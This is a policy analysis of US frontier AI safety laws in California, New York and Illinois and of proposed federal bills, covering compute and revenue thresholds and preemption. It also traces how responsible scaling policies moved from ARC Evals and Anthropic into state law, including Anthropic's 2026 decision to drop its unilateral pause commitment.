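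New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does. It adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay its costs. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

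Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start a year later. The act uses the same definitions as the two earlier laws. Its main addition is a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

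### Three developers under the enacted laws

Three hypothetical companies do business in all three states. A rich developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a general model and had revenues of $2 billion last year. A poor developer, funded by investors, used the same number of operations to train its general model but had revenues of only $20 million. A hiring-software company used about 10^23 operations to train a small model that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers, and had revenues of $800 million.

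| Duty | Rich developer | Poor developer | Hiring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes, including risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | Yes | No | No |
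| Pay for an independent audit each year | Illinois, from 2028 | No | No |
| File ownership details and help pay for the regulator | New York | No | No |

The poor developer's model could be as dangerous as the rich developer's, but the poor developer does not have to discuss danger in its transparency report. The report must give the company's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The company must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California.

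Even these duties may be hard to enforce. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. California's clause is worded the same way, so developers with too little revenue to count as large have legal duties in both states but face no fine for neglecting them.

A company with little revenue must still have raised a lot of money to train a model of this size. All three laws measure a company's size by its revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors and no product on sale would count as small.

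The hiring company has no obligations under any of the three. In Illinois, only frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. The hiring company would still have no obligations if it built its product on another firm's frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. If the hiring company fine-tuned the model, its status under New York's definition would still depend on how much computation it had used itself.

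Other laws apply to the hiring tool. Discrimination law binds the employers that use it, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. But these rules apply mainly to employers, who did not build the model and may not be able to inspect it. Of the three companies, the one that built the hiring tool has affected the most people so far, but it is the only one with no duties as a developer under the frontier laws.

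### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A company that trained such a model would still fall outside the law unless its revenues exceeded $50 million in the previous year. It would need more than $500 million to count as a large frontier developer.

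They released the draft to collect comments. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It keeps the 10^26 test and drops the revenue floor, so the poor developer is back in. It then sorts frontier developers into tiers by what they earned and what they spent on AI development over the previous three years:

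- All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer, with revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, would also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government.
- A very large frontier developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether it was controlling catastrophic risk adequately.

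The spending test can change how a company is classified. The developer with $20 million in annual revenue would have taken in $60 million over three years. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI, the federal bill would classify it as a large developer, although the state laws treat it as a small one. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the states do. It adds cyber weapons to the states' list, and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has adopted. The suspension could last up to 45 days at first, and could then be extended by renewable orders of up to 90 days. This power would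 apply to every frontier developer, including those with little revenue.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed her own frontier AI framework, which has not become law either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws.

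| Text | Who is covered | Who has the heaviest duties | Harm that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Everyone covered | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
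| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California | Takes effect January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Above 10^26 and revenue above $50 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | As in California | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
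| FRONTIER Act (House) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years | As in California, with cyber weapons added | Referred to committee, July 2026 |

### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The frontier moves every few months, but 10^26 stays where it is. Over time, this causes errors in both directions.

The threshold of 10^26 operations will cover models that are nowhere near the frontier. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, using "frontier" in its ordinary sense of most advanced. He also cited estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025, but Epoch projected 239 by 2030. All of those will legally count as frontier models, though most will be well behind the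 best of their day.

That may be justified, since a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear. But sponsors who promised to regulate only a few companies will have to explain why the law covers ordinary products from smaller developers.

The more serious error is to miss capable models that were trained with less computation. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many. The trend may not hold, but even a much slower one would eventually let models of the same capability fall below a fixed threshold.

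DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already shown how far below the line a strong model could be. It reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of the American threshold. Sexton lists a successor of that model, DeepSeek V4, among his seven frontier models.

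Computation has become a poor guide to ability for reasons besides better training methods. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's skill with far less computation. A model can also do better by working longer on each question, and the laws do not count computation that happens after training. They do count reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason. Sexton adds that agent systems, which let a model operate other software by itself, pose risks that rules about models do not cover.

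Because the duties begin above 10^26 operations, companies may also be tempted to stay just below the threshold. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations would trigger none of them. *Legal Considerations* connects this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

None of the three states lets a regulator change the number; the legislature would have to pass a new law. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, New York's office can propose amendments in annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029.

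The FRONTIER Act would give a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, power to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. When setting them, the official would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason a dangerous model might need less computation than before, so they are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official could not do. A defender of the bill could reply that Congress should decide when to regulate more companies, and that small developers need assurance that an agency will not gradually extend the rules to them. That is reasonable, but if the thresholds covered too few models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them, which could be slower than letting the official do it.

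### Computation, capability or revenue?

The legal argument for a compute test is that it provides certainty. A regulator can check after training how much computation was used, and nobody has to decide what "dangerous" means. That matters when the law imposes penalties, because a company is entitled to know whether a rule applies to it. *Legal Considerations* judges computation the best technical proxy, ahead of parameter count and dataset size, because it is the most closely related to performance and is hard to manipulate. But it points out that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

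A capability test is closer to what legislators care about. It would cover a capable model trained with little compute and exclude a weak one trained with a lot. Sexton favours definitions that officials can adjust as models improve, ideally based on capability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer might learn that it had duties only after it should have begun to meet them. A broad description of capabilities also invites disputes about its meaning, while a precise list of tests can become outdated as quickly as a compute threshold.

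Legislators could leave the details to an agency, which can hire specialists and revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. *Legal Considerations* warns that this has become riskier at the federal level. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that stretched a vague definition of "frontier" to cover new models could easily lose in court. If Congress wants the definition to keep up with new models, it should specify what the agency may change.

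Revenue tests identify the companies that can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff, though they don't measure how dangerous a model is. Revenue is also easy to verify. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that the bill would leave smaller innovators free to build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

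Spending on AI seems a better measure than revenue, because it is closer to what a company is trying to build. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, likewise defines spending on AI research and development and excludes general overheads. But like any rule based on a company's size, a spending test will not cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities. Newsom raised this objection in 2024.

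Putting a few models in the wrong group does limited damage if the law mostly requires documents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Misclassification matters much more if the law can halt a model, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. For such a law, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 had the better design. It used computation as a clear first test and added a performance test to cover models that reached similar performance with less computation.

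### What preemption would remove

Under the US Constitution, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject. Both House texts would do so, but to different extents.

The June draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This ban covers every AI model, whereas the draft's safety duties apply only to frontier models. States could still regulate how people use models after release, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace the three state frontier laws. It would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

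The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its preemption has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, rules on how businesses use AI, protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. Whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

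Supporters of preemption argue that models cross state borders as soon as they go online, so developers in effect have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, promises developers "a single, clear national standard". Londoño argues more broadly that the United States has learned from other digital technologies how costly and confusing a patchwork of state rules can be. Sexton thinks that only the federal government can keep one definition up to date across the country and that it has better access to technical advice.

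At present, however, the state laws differ very little. The three states copied one definition, one revenue threshold and most of the duties they impose from each other, so a company that complies in Illinois will already meet most of California's requirements. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction, since a fourth state could choose a different threshold or its own capability test.

Opponents doubt that Congress will keep the rules strong. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft takes the current floor for state legislation "and turns it into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. When Pritzker signed his state's law, Capitol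 News Illinois quoted him as saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many were "captive to special interests". States can also try out ideas first. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act closely resembles the one that Illinois had enacted weeks earlier.

The FRONTIER Act would give the public some protections that the states do not, including the outside assessments and the power to suspend a model. In that respect it improves on the June draft. But large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and nothing in the preemption clause delays preemption until then. For some months, a company might have no enforceable duty to publish or follow a framework.

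The clause on incident reporting may also cover more than its sponsors intended. It applies to reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill defines an AI developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. The hiring company would have no federal duty to report serious failures of its software, because its model is far below 10^26 operations, and on a literal reading a state could not require it to report them either. The state's lawyers would have to argue that the clause concerns only the largest models, and their best evidence would be its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting".

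## How did "responsible scaling" pass from a company document into law?

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. People first called these documents responsible scaling policies, or RSPs, the name Anthropic gave its own in September 2023. ("Scaling" means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computation.) The state laws do not use that name. They also leave out the firmest promise in Anthropic's original policy, to stop training a model if the safeguards for it were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

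### A non-profit's idea

ARC Evals, the part of the American non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, devised the responsible scaling policy (RSP). It is now a separate organisation called METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which it published under its old name on 26 September 2023, defined an RSP as a statement of the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which continuing to deploy models or make them more capable would be too dangerous. The post credited Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, with much of the design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language".

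Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating" the framework (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic was the first company to adopt the idea and did a great deal to promote it.

Politicians were using the phrase by then too. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a California bill under which AI laboratories "would be required to practice responsible scaling", according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The release is undated, but it links to a *TIME* report on the bill published on 13 September, six days before Anthropic's policy. In a speech at the CogX festival, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, invited developers to put forward plans for "responsible capability scaling", the news site TechInformed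 reported. ARC Evals' post of 26 September cites a Donelan speech on the subject.

Wiener, Donelan's department and Anthropic all had links to ARC. Wiener's office had consulted ARC about the bill and quoted Christiano in support of it. Christiano also sat on the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's first partners, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. Nobody has documented who coined "responsible scaling", but shared experts explain its spread better than corporate lobbying does. A few specialists seem to have taken the idea to a company, a state senator and a British ministry at about the same time.

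Responsible scaling first took legislative form in Wiener's bill, SB 294, a statement of intent without full legal text. Developers would have had to disclose what they were testing for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. An outside body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits.

### How the first policy worked

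Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

Biological weapons were the policy's main example of misuse. For a model that might help someone make one, the procedure had four steps:

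1. **Set a threshold.** A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. By "catastrophe", Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. **Test for it.** Anthropic would test a model every three months, and during training whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.
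3. **Put safeguards in place.** Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would make its security strong enough that terrorists and criminal hackers were unlikely to steal the model. Before releasing it, leading experts would have to try to extract seriously useful help with a weapon, and fail.
4. **Pause if the safeguards are late.** If a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, training would stop.

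Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the warning comes at 10 units and the danger at 60, a model that shows no warning signs at just under 10 units is next tested at just under 40, still short of 60. The margin was meant to let training continue safely during the tests.

After a pause, Anthropic would assess how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the required security was in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. But if Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and continue. This was reasonable for a new science, since a bad test might halt a harmless model, but it left the company to judge whether its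 own test was too cautious.

The policy had one broad exception: Anthropic could loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. ARC Evals had suggested a wider exception that covered ordinary competitors. Under that proposal, a developer could continue if it believed that others' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

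Anthropic was stricter than ARC Evals about rivals but required less outside checking. ARC Evals wanted "key stakeholders" to be able to verify that a company was keeping its commitments, and outsiders to be able to criticise them. Anthropic assigned most of the checking to its own people. A "Responsible Scaling Officer" would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic promised to publish test results "where possible", but did not commit to letting an outsider audit its compliance.

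### The British menu

In September 2023, Donelan asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI replied, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 27 October, the government published their answers along with its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). "Responsible capability scaling" was the first of nine processes on the list.

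Anthropic wrote in its answer, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea, and called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* says the company had sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, so officials knew about the commitment three weeks before they published their list.

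The list's version of the pause was weaker. It advised companies to commit in advance to taking certain steps in development or deployment only if specific safeguards were in place, which amounts to a conditional pause. But the practice that mentions pausing by name covers only "preparations to pause", such as warning customers that they might lose access. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan telling the House of Commons that she often described responsible capability scaling as "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers", a comparison that likewise implies a warning but no obligation to act on it.

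In other respects, companies would do more under the British version than Anthropic had offered to do. They would tell the authorities when a model reached a risk threshold, and again before releasing it. They would define thresholds precisely enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They would also accept "external verification", such as independent audits.

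None of this was compulsory. The government called its list "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said that the list should not be read as policy. It considered the companies "best placed" to decide what applied to them. The government endorsed the kind of neutral testing that its taskforce had called for the previous month in a progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (UK Government, 2023), but left it to the companies to order the tests.

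### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

In March 2024, *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with the British list and found that the policy mentioned contact with governments only in the emergency exception. The paper recommended that companies alert the authorities when a model reached a set threshold, and accept outside scrutiny of their testing methods and results at ASL-3 or sooner.

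IAPS's main criticism was that Anthropic's thresholds were relative. Anthropic asked whether a model "substantially" increased a risk compared with a world without such models, while IAPS wanted an absolute measure. When a risk is already high, a small relative increase can add more risk than a large relative increase in a low one. If the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and a model doubles it, the model adds 1 in 100,000. If the chance is already 1 in 100, a model that raises it by just a tenth adds 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times as much.

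Other industries have set a maximum tolerable frequency for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. In the literature that IAPS surveyed, this maximum ranged from 10^-4 to 10^-10 a year, or from one accident in ten thousand years to one in ten billion. Levels considered "broadly acceptable" are generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested that ASL-4 should begin at a figure within the maximum range and ASL-3 at a hundredth of that figure. The full version of IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* explains that the figures apply to a model's risk before safeguards. A company that chose 10^-4 would therefore class a model as ASL-4 if, without safeguards, it would cause more than one such accident in ten thousand years, and as ASL-3 if it would cause more than one in a million years. IAPS thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than this.

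AI has too short a history for anyone to measure a one-in-a-million risk from it, so any such estimate would depend heavily on expert judgement. But a number would at least show the public how much risk a company regarded as tolerable, which the word "substantially" does not. IAPS thought that a government agency or an industry body should eventually set a standard, rather than leaving each company to choose its own.

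### Sixteen signatures and a new name

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, spread the idea well beyond Anthropic. The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

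The structure was the one ARC Evals had proposed. A company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if it could not. Signatories promised, more firmly than in the British list, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. Yet each company set its own thresholds, and the outside check was weak. Signatories had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by saying that they took no part.

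The commitments used the term "safety framework", not "responsible scaling policy". OpenAI had already called its own document a Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. By September 2024, AISI, the British institute set up at Bletchley, was inviting companies and researchers to a conference on "frontier AI safety frameworks".

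None of the companies explained at the time why it avoided the original name. They probably did so because it was the title of a competitor's policy, and because adopting it might seem to admit that their earlier scaling had been irresponsible. A document with a neutral term was probably also easier for sixteen companies to sign. "Responsible scaling" was disappearing just as the kind of document it described became standard, so counting uses of a phrase can be a poor way to measure influence.

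### What the states kept

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, and weighs the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also cover security, internal governance and the use of third parties to assess risks. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same requirement.

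This part of the law clearly came from the companies' own practice. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to put them on a level footing. But the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three advocacy groups as the bill's official sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

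The states strengthened the idea in two ways. They made it illegal for a company to ignore its framework, which in 2023 was only a promise. They also covered smaller harms, counting any incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while Anthropic's first policy was concerned with thousands of deaths.

The laws are weaker on pausing than the policies that inspired them. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it makes its decisions, but does not require it to stop in response to any result. Earlier bills went further. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also banned deploying such models, but amendments that aligned the law with California's removed the ban.

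| Text | What happens if safeguards are not ready | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' proposal, September 2023 | The company pauses, unless rivals make that too dangerous | Outsiders can verify and criticise |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | The company pauses, except in an extreme emergency | None promised on compliance |
| British list, October 2023 | The company does not take certain steps, and prepares to pause | Recommended |
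| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The company explains outsiders' role, if any |
| State laws, 2025 and 2026 | The company does whatever its own framework provides | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028; no compulsory audit elsewhere |

### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic kept revising its policy. In October 2024, it stopped treating early signs of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought such signs justified them. It also lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable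 levels", and said the policy helped Anthropic meet its Seoul commitments.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include making strong arguments that a model will not help cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

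Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused development to improve its safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

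Under the policy, Anthropic will still delay what it calls highly capable models, those that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it matches their safety. Anthropic is unlikely to have either kind of evidence in a close race between companies that keep their work secret.

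Critics of the change can cite Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which, to avoid a "race to the bottom", left other developers' language models out of the baseline for measuring risk. Anthropic explained then that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The 2026 policy lets the company justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models unavoidably pose. The change also weakens an early argument for RSPs. Anthropic had hoped they would start a "race to the top" in which competition rewarded safety, but it now expects that competition may punish the company that stops.

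Anthropic could have kept the promise and added ARC Evals' exception for dangerous rivals, which would have required it to try everything else first and announce that its own work was no longer safe. The new policy keeps some of that openness but no longer treats going ahead as an exception to a rule. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify a decision, the board and the trust must approve the decision, and the company must publish an account of its rivals' safeguards and its own efforts to win regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

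The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, whose promise not to develop or deploy did not depend on what rivals did. A company might reply that it may define intolerable risk relative to the risks others already impose, but then the promise was weaker than it seemed in 2024.

Whether Anthropic is right depends on how others would respond if it paused. If rivals carried on and governments did nothing, a pause would mostly change who was in the lead. But it might achieve a lot if a leading company's announcement that it could not continue safely frightened legislators into acting or persuaded a competitor to stop too. Nobody knows which is more likely, because no leading developer has tried it.

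Anthropic now makes a weaker promise than it did in 2023, but it gives outsiders more information with which to judge it. The company promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If a risk report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need, independent experts must also review the report and may publish their disagreements. The first policy had no comparable provisions.

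### When a company can rewrite the rule

These revisions matter because the state laws require a company to follow a framework that it writes and can change. Suppose a large developer in California has a framework that requires it to stop training any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a test shows that its newest model could. The developer can be fined if it ignores the framework, but it may not have broken the requirement to follow it if it first amends the framework to let training continue with closer monitoring.

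SB 53 puts some limits on this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Still, the public might not learn that a company had weakened its framework until a month afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter here, since the company promises to publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect.

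Companies also have a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment to pause but would be hard to penalize for breaking one to "consider appropriate measures". A company can reduce this risk by keeping its voluntary commitments separate from the documents it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic covers SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, and says its RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. So the February change did not necessarily alter anything that California can enforce. This arrangement makes sense for a company that has to satisfy several governments, but it also lets a developer put its strongest promises in a document that no state enforces.

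Even small changes can be hard for an outsider to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic treated a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, replaced this test with two alternatives. Either Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research. The baseline for doubling also changed and now includes the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. It is unclear whether a model would now reach the threshold sooner or later, which matters because the threshold helps determine when independent experts must review a risk report.

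A defender of the state laws could say that they were meant to make companies publish their policies. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature said it intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would depend partly on the developers. Fixed rules might also lock in bad tests, and Anthropic had reasons for some of its changes. If a company has to publish and justify each revision, journalists, customers and staff can object, and legislators can see when voluntary limits are failing.

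The audits in Illinois may help, but only if the auditors can judge whether a company's framework is adequate. If they can only check whether the company followed it, companies with weak frameworks will pass most easily. To make a pause dependable, a legislature would have to write the condition for it into the statute or give an official the power to order one, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would.

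### Is "responsible scaling" a fair name?

Critics say the term "responsible scaling" assumes that companies will keep building more powerful models and leaves open only how they do it. A policy on responsible lending similarly assumes that the bank will lend. In Entman's terms, the name frames carelessness as the problem and the developer's own good conduct as the remedy. It does not suggest that anyone else might decide whether the scaling should happen.

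Jack Stilgoe, the academic who had complained about "frontier AI", made a version of this argument in *Figuring on Biggering* in the week of the Bletchley summit. He called responsible capability scaling a lesson in why governments should not simply import companies' framing into policy. The people who build AI have every incentive to put off a proper assessment of its risks, he argued, and may be the worst placed to make one. He also thought that the term left out how growth affects society. One car endangers the people near it, but thousands of cars also pollute a city and force it to rebuild its streets, which no test of a single car would reveal. Tests under an RSP have the same limitation, because they measure what a model can do and not what happens when a billion people depend on it. But Stilgoe was wrong to treat the idea as purely the companies' own, because ARC Evals also had a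 part in it.

ARC Evals edited its post a month after publication because some early readers feared it would seem to present responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. The revised text says that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that RSPs are not meant to replace regulation "now or in the future".

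Supporters saw the RSP as a conditional pause, which people could agree on even if they disagreed about the danger. Those who expected a catastrophe could support it because it would halt development when the warning signs appeared, as could those who thought the fears were exaggerated and expected work to continue because the signs would never appear. Christiano, in backing Wiener's 2023 bill, said such policies could remove most of the risk "while preserving almost all of the upside". ARC Evals admitted that the approach depended on tests accurate enough to detect the danger in time, and that nobody could be sure of building them.

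In 2023, the supporters' reading fitted the text better than the critics', because Anthropic's policy contained a promise to stop. It fits less well now, because the company has dropped the unilateral promise but kept the title. ARC Evals insisted that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and that view has held up better than the hope that companies would keep them under competition.

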